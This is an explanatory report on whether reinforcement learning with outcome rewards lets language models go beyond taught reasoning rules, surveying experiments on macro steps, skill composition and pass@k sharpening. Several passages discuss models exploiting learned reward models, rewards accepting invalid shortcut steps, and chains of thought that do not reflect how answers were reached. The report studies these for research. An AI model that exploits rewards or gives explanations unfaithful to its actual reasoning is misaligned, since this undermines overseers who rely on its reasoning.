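# Whether language models explain themselves faithfully after reinforcement learning takes their reasoning past the rules they were taught

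## What are taught rules, reinforcement learning and faithful explanations?

Large language models are programs that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since late 2024, AI developers have trained many of them to write out their reasoning before they answer. People read that reasoning to check the answer, find mistakes, or see whether the model is doing something its developers would not want. These uses assume that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. That assumption is less safe when the last stage of training rewards correct results without specifying a method. The model may then come to use steps that nobody taught it, and its written reasoning may show those steps, omit them, or show others instead.

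### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect questions with example answers, often including the working, and train the model to give a higher probability to each token of those answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, did this with worked solutions to about 7,000 school maths problems. A taught rule is a reasoning step that a model learned from examples in either stage.

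In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from example answers. An automatic check scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the text of the better ones more likely. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024), where a checking function replaced the learned model of human preferences used in earlier reinforcement learning on language models. For a maths problem, the function compares the final number with the known answer. For a program, it runs tests, which many different programs can pass. Fine-tuning normally makes one or two passes over the data, while RLVR may make hundreds or thousands over the same few problems, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

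Some developers skip SFT. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI did so in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score of its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning. In this report, "starting model" means the model just before reinforcement learning, with or without SFT.

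### A toy task with a complete list of rules

Nobody can list all the rules an ordinary model was taught, because its pretraining text is too large to search for every pattern of reasoning. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by using an artificial language of 20 letters, in which each letter can stand for one or more longer strings. In one of their grammars, q can replace nd, s can replace iq, and a can replace qs. They pretrained a small model from scratch on random chains of these replacements. Each step made one replacement, in either direction, and the chains were not directed at any goal.

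In the rewarded task, which came next, the model receives a string such as ndiq and has to reduce it to the letter a. With the taught rules, ndiq takes three steps: ndiq → qiq → qs → a. The reward is 1 if the lines have the right format, each line begins with the string that ended the previous one, and the last string is a. Otherwise it is 0. The check does not test whether each step follows the grammar.

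Attempts can therefore earn the reward in more than one way. The attempt ndiq → qiq → a earns it, and its second step combines two taught rules (iq becomes s, then qs becomes a). A written step that validly combines several taught rules is called a macro step. The attempt ndiq → aiq → a also earns the reward, although no series of reductions in the grammar leads from nd to a, or from aiq to a. An observer who saw only the rewards could not tell the invalid shortcut from the valid one.

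The same researchers built a second version using logic circuits and Qwen3-4B, an existing open model. They used SFT to teach the model to remove one logic gate at a time. Given g₁ = B XOR B and g₂ = A XOR g₁, the model learns to write g₁ = 0, since anything XOR itself is 0, and then g₂ = A. A macro step goes straight from A XOR (B XOR B) to A.

### How a reward changes the model

Both versions use outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer and sometimes on its format. *DeepSeek-R1* also used outcome rewards, combining an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two types. Outcome rewards are reliable if the checker is, but they give no direct information about which steps helped. Process rewards give more, but they usually come from a second trained model, which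 can be biased and may be exploited by the model in training. DeepSeek-AI said it used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks because of this risk of exploitation.

A widely used algorithm for turning rewards into changes in the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same problem, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

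$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in attempts with a negative advantage. Other terms in the formula keep each update small and keep the model close to a reference version of itself.

If four attempts get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. In general, if n of the G attempts succeed, each success gets √((G−n)/n) and each failure gets −√(n/(G−n)), so rarer successes get more weight. In a group of 16, the size that DeepSeek-AI used, a lone success gets about +3.87. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing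 from the group. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the advantage is just the reward minus the group mean, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the four-attempt example.

With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, whatever each step contributed. Suppose one of the three failures ran ndiq → qiq and then stopped. Its only step was correct but would still receive −0.58. If the success had been ndiq → aiq → a, both of its invalid steps would have received +1.73. Some of this cancels out over many groups, because a step that appears as often in failures as in successes gets no net push. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for process rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it.

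Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is a simpler alternative that trains the model to imitate only the successful attempts. In the example, it would discard the three failures and train the model to imitate every token of the one success.

### Counting what a model can already do

To find out whether reinforcement learning added anything, one needs a measure of what the starting model could do before it. A single attempt is a poor guide, since the model samples its text at random and may fail a problem that it sometimes solves. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

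$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@16 of about 15%, and a pass@1024 of nearly 100%. The choice of k can therefore change what a comparison seems to show. Suppose training raises the success rate on this problem from 1% to 30%. At k = 16, the score rises from 15% to more than 99%, which looks like a new ability. At k = 1024, the model scores nearly 100% both before and after training, so the gain looks like greater reliability in something it could already do. A model that fails 1,024 times may still have a small chance of success, because a solution that comes up once in 100,000 attempts gives a pass@1024 of only about 1%. Researchers dispute how much pass@k can show about new reasoning in large models.

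In practice p is unknown. The standard estimate comes from Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct one. With one success in 100 attempts, the estimate for k = 16 is exactly 16%. Putting the observed 1% into the formula above gives 14.9%, and the paper shows that this shortcut is too low on average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate needs at least k attempts, so estimating pass@1024 without bias takes at least 1,024 attempts at each problem.

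### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. The chain can affect the answer because the model generates each token with all the earlier text as input. An after-the-fact explanation is the account the model gives after answering, for instance when a user asks how it got the result, so it cannot have affected that answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, doubts that such accounts come from introspection, because the model produces them by the same process as any other output and has no access to information about how it made its prediction. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision the model is supposed to explain.

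A chain of thought may not affect the answer, even though it comes first. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases in which something before the chain already determines the answer. The chain then looks like the steps that led to the answer, but it only justifies it.

### What faithfulness means

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, and much later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They thought an explanation with high plausibility and low faithfulness may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a persuasive explanation, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

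A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model works. They also ruled out human ratings as a test of faithfulness, because a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the process behind it, so people will nearly always be able to find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

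Researchers cannot simply look up the process that produced a model's answer and compare it with the model's explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a model's strategies are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word, and that its own developers cannot read them. Tests of faithfulness therefore use indirect signs, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats their validity as an open problem.

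Faithfulness is separate from correctness, both of the final answer and of the derivation. A model can reach the right answer through a wrong derivation. Uesato and colleagues measured this as "trace error", the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one bad step. It was 19.8% for a model they had trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, without SFT, though the figure was 31.7% if one rater's objection was enough and 7.9% if both had to object. A derivation can also be valid without being the one the model used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives a similar example for systems that cite documents. A model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that contains this fact. It may have taken the answer from the document, or already known it and found a document to match. The citation is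 correct in both cases, but faithful only if the model took the answer from the document. An explanation can also be faithful but wrong, as when a model relies on a false rule and writes that rule down.

Some papers instead use "faithful" for text that agrees with a source. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this is the traditional meaning in research on text generation. Two methods from February 2026, both named FaithRL, are closer to this meaning than to Jacovi and Goldberg's. *FaithRL* (2026) rewards reasoning steps that the required evidence supports. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that GRPO with outcome rewards makes "faithfulness hallucinations" worse in chains of thought that end in correct answers. That finding concerns the content of the steps, and a model could write only well-supported steps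 and still get its answer some other way.

### Why an outcome reward leaves faithfulness open

Two models given the same circuit as before could both write g₁ = 0, then g₂ = A, then the answer A. The first would get the answer wrong without the intermediate lines, while the second has come to recognize the whole pattern and would still answer A if they were deleted. An outcome reward gives both the same score because it depends only on the answer, not on whether the written steps produced it. A process reward would not separate them either, since the steps are identical and valid. As *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, a reward model has access only to the text, not to the computation behind it.

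There may still be some indirect pressure towards faithful reasoning. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, attempts with useful steps will succeed more often, and GRPO will reinforce them. This pressure disappears once the model can answer without the steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a chain of thought can fail as an explanation. It may be detailed and easy to check but have no causal link to the answer, or the answer may depend heavily on a chain that is too vague or incomplete for a reader to follow.

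## Can reinforcement learning take a model past the rules it was taught?

Reinforcement learning can take a model past the rules it was taught, at least in small experiments where researchers know exactly what those rules were. After this training, models have combined taught rules in ways they were not shown, and have learned to apply several rules in a single valid step. The results are much weaker when a problem needs an idea that cannot be built from the taught rules. Researchers disagree about how much rule-combining a model must have seen before reinforcement learning starts.

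### Shorter derivations in an artificial language

Abdulsalam and colleagues invented the 20-letter language their model used, so they could check every step it wrote. They pretrained the model on chains of 5 to 50 replacements, with each chain starting from a random string. Some replacements shortened the string, as when nd became q, and others lengthened it, but each line applied only one rule.

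For the rewarded task, the researchers made each problem by lengthening a single letter through repeated replacements. The task was difficult because the model could write only 256 tokens per attempt and had to write out the string before and after every replacement. At level 1, a solution that applied one rule at a time fitted within the limit. At level 2 it was one step too long, at level 3 two steps, and so on up to level 5. Training used levels 1 to 3, with 60% of the problems at level 1. Levels 4 and 5 appeared only in the tests.

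The starting model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each (pass@1024). It solved 10 of the 16 problems at level 1, 3 of 16 at level 2, 1 of 16 at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

The starting model failed all 32,768 attempts at the 32 hardest problems, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 10,000 but doesn't prove that it could never have solved them. The model did not practise on those two levels, so it must have carried over something it learned from the easier ones.

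Rule-by-rule solutions were too long above level 1, so the trained model had to be taking shortcuts, and the reward would have accepted invalid ones. The researchers therefore sorted its steps into four kinds:

- A single-rule step makes one replacement, such as ndiq → qiq.
- A macro step, such as qiq → a, makes several replacements that depend on each other.
- A parallel step makes independent replacements in different places. In ndiq → qs, nd becomes q and iq becomes s.
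- A spurious step, such as ndiq → aiq, matches no combination of rules.

Early successes relied mostly on single-rule steps. Macro steps became more common from around iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps at around iteration 12,500, and parallel steps came later still. The model built up a stock of these shortcuts, finding new macro steps fastest at around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the macro steps it wrote were ones it had used at earlier checkpoints. Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved faster at first but levelled off sooner and produced many more spurious steps.

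Shortcuts increased the reward because of the length limit. At level 2, an attempt that applies one rule at a time runs out of tokens and gets no reward, while an attempt that merges two of the steps can finish.

### What pretraining had to supply

The macro steps depended on how the researchers arranged the pretraining data. When they generated a chain, they chose each replacement at random from those available, but gave extra weight to the ones that shorten the string. If three lengthening replacements and one shortening replacement are available, the shortening one has a probability of 1/4 with a weight of 1, and 4/7 with the weight of 4 used in the main experiment.

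A higher weight makes shortening steps more common and makes them follow one another more often. Either change could have helped the model. To separate the two, the researchers built another dataset in which shortening steps were about as common as they are with a weight of 2, but came in a row less often. The model pretrained on it behaved much like the one pretrained with a weight of 1, which never reliably developed macro or parallel steps. So the higher weight helped because shortening steps followed one another more often, not because they were more common.

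This limits how new the macro steps were. A model that has often seen qiq → qs followed by qs → a has already seen qiq turned into a in two steps. Reinforcement learning turned such sequences into single steps, and then into complete solutions that the starting model almost never produced.

### Boolean circuits

In the artificial language, each macro step is a fixed string, so the model might have memorized a list of rewarded replacements. The experiment with Qwen3-4B tests this, because variable names change from one circuit to the next. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included Boolean logic, so the researchers also replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens, whose functions the model had to learn during SFT. The limit was 128 tokens, and in the four harder groups of circuits the model had to save one, two, three or four lines to stay within it.

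After SFT, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits in each of the four harder groups, with 16 attempts per circuit. Every solution contained at least one valid macro step, and none relied on an invalid step, although the reward depended only on the final answer.

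One of the shortcuts replaces X OR (Y XOR Y) with X. Take this circuit:

g₁ = B XOR B

g₂ = A OR g₁

The first taught step is again g₁ = 0, which leaves g₂ = A OR 0. OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1, so A OR 0 always equals A, and the second taught step is g₂ = A. The macro step goes straight from A OR (B XOR B) to A, so a reader no longer sees the line g₁ = 0. The same shortcut works when A and B are larger expressions.

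SFT had not demonstrated this shortcut, and no problem in reinforcement learning had required it. The model still applied it correctly on 7 of the 9 test circuits where it was available. Abdulsalam and colleagues report the results for four shortcuts, none of which SFT had demonstrated:

| Shortcut | Required in reinforcement learning | Test circuits where the model applied it correctly |
|---|---|---|
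| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model's success on 7 of 9 circuits goes only slightly beyond its training. In training, it had to simplify X XOR (Y XOR Y), which meant reducing the inner part to 0 and then simplifying X XOR 0. The untrained shortcut has the same inner part, but the model then has to simplify X OR 0.

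The shortcut that the model never used, absorption, simplifies X OR (X AND Y) to X. It is valid because the expression is 1 when X is 1 and 0 when X is 0. But X AND Y does not reduce to a constant, so the model could not reach this result by replacing the inner gate with 0 or 1 and then simplifying the outer one. Absorption is a standard law in logic textbooks, so if the model had been recalling Boolean algebra from pretraining, one might have expected it to use absorption at least once in 11 circuits. The sample is small, but the result fits the view that the model was extending what it had practised.

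### Longer combinations of known steps

A model can also go beyond its examples by putting familiar steps in a new order, without shortening any of them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 small functions that change a string, each with an uninformative name. func_15 puts « and » around each character, and func_16 deletes any character that repeats the one before it. The order matters. Starting from aab, func_16 followed by func_15 gives «a»«b». The reverse order gives «a»«a»«b», because after func_15 no two neighbouring characters are the same, so func_16 deletes nothing.

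The researchers first taught the functions one at a time. They showed the model a definition, collected its correct derivations, and trained it on those derivations with the definition removed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, giving it only the functions' names. The tests combined different functions from those combined in training, so the model could not succeed by memorizing pairs.

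Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and close to zero on longer combinations. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy on three functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four functions from 1% to 15%, though the training included no combinations of more than two. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs improved accuracy on three functions by less than one percentage point.

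The model also ignored part of the combination less often and misread how the functions fitted together less often, and 55% of its remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong. So it seems to have learned a general procedure for applying one function to the result of another. It is harder to say whether that procedure was new to the model. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that pretraining may already have exposed a large model to similar patterns of combination, in which case reinforcement learning may have strengthened an ability it already had.

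A problem with more functions is also longer, so a model might cope with it just by repeating a familiar procedure more times. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated length from combination with the number game Countdown, in which the player has to reach a target using each given number once. For example, a player given 4, 3, 2 and 2 can reach 16 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers, using GRPO and no SFT.

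The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, handled longer puzzles fairly well, solving 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. To test new combinations at a fixed length, the researchers removed all puzzles built on the pattern A/B + C and its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D. The model still learned to use the missing patterns.

Before reinforcement learning, the model could already write expressions of these forms, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even when the researchers let it make 512 times as many attempts as in training. Reinforcement learning therefore mainly improved its ability to recognize when a pattern would work. It is also less certain which rules the model had been taught here than in the artificial language, because nobody controlled what the Qwen models' earlier training data included about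 arithmetic.

Park and colleagues found that the shape of a solution affected its difficulty more than length did. In A/(B − C/D), for example, the model has to write the first division sign before it writes the complicated expression that A is divided by. On four-number answers whose outermost operation was division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when each side of the division had two numbers, 77% when the first side had three, and 61% when the second side had three.

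### When a rule changes

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a card game and then tested it with one rule changed. The model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the new values. The model started at 11.5% accuracy under the changed rule. More supervised fine-tuning (SFT) under the old rule reduced this to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning under the old rule raised it to 15.0%.

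The contrast was larger in a navigation task. The model trained with compass directions and then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%.

These results are only partial evidence on whether a model can go past the rules it was taught, though they are often cited to show that reinforcement learning teaches general rules. The prompt gave the new rule, so the model had to apply it rather than discover it. SFT on one fixed rule seems to have damaged the model's ability to follow a different one, while reinforcement learning preserved and slightly improved that ability. Reinforcement learning also relied on an earlier round of SFT to stabilize the model's output format. The gap between the two methods may also depend on the choice of training examples. *Why Does RL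 Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes to narrow it by filtering the SFT data.

### Experiments that found less

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found no new forms of reasoning. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic with 11 numbers, written as unfamiliar symbols. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the result and has to find the starting number.

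A model could solve either kind of problem in two ways. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation but leaves the model with an equation to solve in an inversion problem. Backward reasoning starts from the result and undoes the operations, which suits inversion. The researchers used SFT on problems of two to five operations to teach some models one method and other models both. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine operations.

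The model that had learned only forward reasoning scored 10.7% on the longer inversion problems before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after it. It never found the backward method, although using it would have earned more reward. The model that had learned both methods rose from 27.1% to 94.1% on the same problems because it learned which method to use for which problem. Reinforcement learning could also improve a method the model already had. The model with only backward reasoning went from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion, but only when the rewarded problems were harder than those in supervised fine-tuning.

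The researchers then linked several small problems so that each answer fed into the next problem. Reinforcement learning used chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially on these chains if SFT had included chains of two, but it didn't improve if SFT had included no chains, even though it could do the individual problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions after being taught only single functions.

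The results on mathematics problems were also discouraging. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on each skill in a pair, then tested it on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%, but accuracy on most combined problems rose by only a few percentage points or not at all. For example, training on greatest common divisors and polynomial roots did not improve accuracy on problems that combined the two. The best two pairs gained 7.5 and 15 percentage points, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a similar one.

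They also built test problems on which the practised method fails. A model might practise on polynomials that it can solve by trying simple fractions as roots, and then get

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

This equation has no rational solutions. It can be solved by substituting x = t − 2/t, which turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. Multiplying by t⁵ gives a quadratic equation in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4, either of which gives x. Nothing in the practised method leads to this substitution.

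On test problems of this sort, accuracy was often still 0% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on one group improved by 10 points, but the model was still using the old method, which worked on some easier variants. In a group about the rank of matrices, accuracy fell by 30 points from about 70%, while accuracy on the practised problems rose by 56 points. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model less able to abandon the familiar method. The models were of modest size and trained on 1,000 problems, so the results do not show what larger models or longer training could achieve.

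### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whether the rewarded problems require the model to combine what it knows, and in whether the starting model ever succeeds at doing so. These differences could explain much of the disagreement. The second matters because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

Both conditions appear in a result from Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, who worked with the same kind of string task as Yuan and colleagues. Suppose a share p of the model's attempts contains a certain piece of reasoning. Let r₁ be the success rate of attempts that contain it, r₀ the success rate of those that don't, and R the overall success rate. The share among successful attempts is then higher than p by

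$$\frac{p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)}{R}$$

If 1% of attempts combine two rules, and these attempts succeed half the time while the others succeed 5% of the time, the overall success rate R is 5.45%. About 9% of successful attempts then combine the rules, compared with 1% of all attempts, so training on rewards will make combining more common. This effect disappears if the problems are just as easy without combining (r₁ = r₀) or if the model never combines the rules (p = 0).

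The designs differ on both points:

| Experiment | Combining in the examples before reinforcement learning | What the rewarded problems required | Effect on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulsalam and colleagues, artificial language | Sequences of single rules | Shortcuts, in 40% of problems | Large gain |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Single functions | Almost none |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Pairs of functions | Gains on three and four functions |
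| Sun and colleagues | No special examples | Separate skills | Little or none |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chains of two problems | Chains of three to five | Substantial gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Chains of three to five | None |

The negative result from Sun and colleagues looks compatible with the positive result from Yuan and colleagues. Sun and colleagues rewarded only separate skills, and Yuan and colleagues also found almost no benefit when they rewarded only single functions. Yuan and colleagues suggest this explanation.

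He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They kept the starting model and the number of training steps the same and changed only the kind of problem they rewarded. The problems involved ways of storing data, such as lists and search trees. A single-step problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might continue by deleting the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

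Training on single steps improved accuracy on those steps but carried over poorly to combined problems, whereas training on combined problems improved accuracy on them and mostly preserved or improved it on single steps. This asymmetry appeared in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and, for mixed insertions and deletions, in two models from other families. It was strongest when the model had to work out separate branches and then merge them. On those problems, every model was almost perfect at single steps, but the whole-task accuracy of the model trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero as the inputs grew longer.

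Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. A model that independently gets 2% of steps wrong will fail about 33% of the time on a 20-step task. According to the theory in He and colleagues, situations that arise midway through a long task may also be rare in single-step training. If so, a low error rate on single steps offers even less assurance about the whole task. Training on combined problems gives the model practice in those situations.

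These results support the first condition, that rewards should require combining. They don't settle what the starting model needs, because He and colleagues did not vary its earlier exposure to combinations. The unsuccessful run by Krishnamurthy and colleagues also rewarded combining. A likely reason it failed is that its rewarded problems began with chains of three, whereas Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve. If the model without examples of chains almost never completed a chain of three, GRPO had hardly any successes to reinforce. Rewarding that model on chains of two first would test this explanation.

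Other evidence suggests that the model needs some way to start combining skills, but that SFT doesn't always have to provide it. In the artificial language, macro steps appeared only after pretraining on sequences of shortening steps. But *TimeThink* (2026), which trained a language model to answer questions about time series, reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 0.18 on questions that required combining skills in a way SFT had not demonstrated. Accuracy on the individual skills rose by only 0.10, so better individual skills do not seem to account for the whole gain.

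Meeting both conditions may still not help much when a problem needs a skill the model lacks. He and colleagues tested their models on tasks that required new skills, such as building search trees in several dimensions or turning a story about medical appointments into a formal problem. Training on combined problems improved results only modestly.

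## Do large pretrained models gain new reasoning, or use what they had more reliably?

In most of the large models that researchers have compared, reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made existing reasoning more reliable. The trained models solve more problems on the first attempt, but when both models get hundreds or thousands of attempts, the ones from before the training usually solve as many or more. Exceptions include a task on which the starting model was weak. Nobody knows exactly which rules these models learned in pretraining, so most of the argument relies on pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, which measures changes in reasoning only indirectly.

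### The sharpening view

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The main mathematics comparison used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, whose developers had applied GRPO directly to the pretrained model with a reward for correct answers only.

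With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models did better. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the largest starting model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Replacing GRPO with any of five other algorithms made little difference.

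Some researchers concluded that reinforcement learning only raises the chance of good attempts that the starting model could already produce. They also concluded that it makes some other good attempts too rare to find.

A starting model might also catch up through lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, each model had solved 25 such problems. The starting model had at least one sound chain for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the 2024 AIME problems, the starting model had a sound chain for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

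Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, looked at the variety of the attempts. They drew 256 attempts at each problem and grouped those with similar text. These are the average numbers of groups per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2025 AIME problems:

| Model | Groups of correct attempts | Groups of incorrect attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.4 | 97.1 |
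| After reinforcement learning | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| After SFT | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| After SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Reinforcement learning removed many kinds of wrong attempt, which helps at k = 1, and some kinds of right attempt, which hurts at large k. SFT added new kinds of right attempt, drawn from an outside source, because its examples came from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning raised the pass@k curve well above the starting model's. The grouping of attempts relies on shared strings of characters, though, so two wordings of one method may count as two approaches.

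### What the support argument rules out

Reinforcement learning of this kind trains a model on its own attempts, so it cannot directly reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument in terms of the model's support, the set of outputs to which the model gives a probability above zero.

Suppose the correct responses to a question have a total probability of c. An idealized update multiplies the probability of each correct response by the same factor, e^β, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new probability of a correct response is

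$$c' = \frac{e^{\beta}c}{1 - c + e^{\beta}c}$$

If c is zero, c′ is also zero, however large β is. But a language model gives every token some probability unless the sampling settings exclude it, so c is almost never exactly zero. If c is 1 in 100,000, a factor of about 100,000 raises it to 50%. Under this argument, training could still turn a success that nobody would have observed into a routine one, as Wu and colleagues point out.

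The practical obstacle is the number of attempts needed to produce a success that training can reinforce. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one in 6,250 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success.

The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on easy problems can therefore make the model more likely to succeed on a hard problem it has never solved. This happened in the artificial language of Abdulsalam and colleagues.

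### Why some problems get harder

The update in the formula never makes a correct response less likely, so pass@k could never fall if the formula described the whole of training. The drops in pass@k that Yue and colleagues observed must therefore have another cause, and the shared parameters are an obvious candidate. Liu (2026) builds a theory on this idea in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*.

In Liu's model, there is a fixed list of strategies that the language model can use on any problem. It picks strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves problem x with probability q_xj. The chance of solving x is then

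$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\, q_{xj}$$

Training shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often on average. Liu proves that if each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, any change that raises pass@1 must make the model less likely to solve at least one problem.

Suppose strategy A always solves 60 of 100 problems, strategy B always solves the other 40, and before training, the model chooses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%. If training raises the probability of A to 90%, pass@1 rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. But with ten attempts at each problem, the starting model solves 99.9% of them, while the trained model solves 86% because it tries B just one time in ten.

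Liu also proves that the starting model must eventually overtake the trained one if, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. This does not happen if one strategy works at least as well as the rest on every problem, because shifting towards it makes no problem harder to solve.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but the theorem cannot establish that for real models. It assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot represent a model that builds a new one. The theorem does explain how a model can improve on average while losing the ability to solve some problems.

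### Longer training

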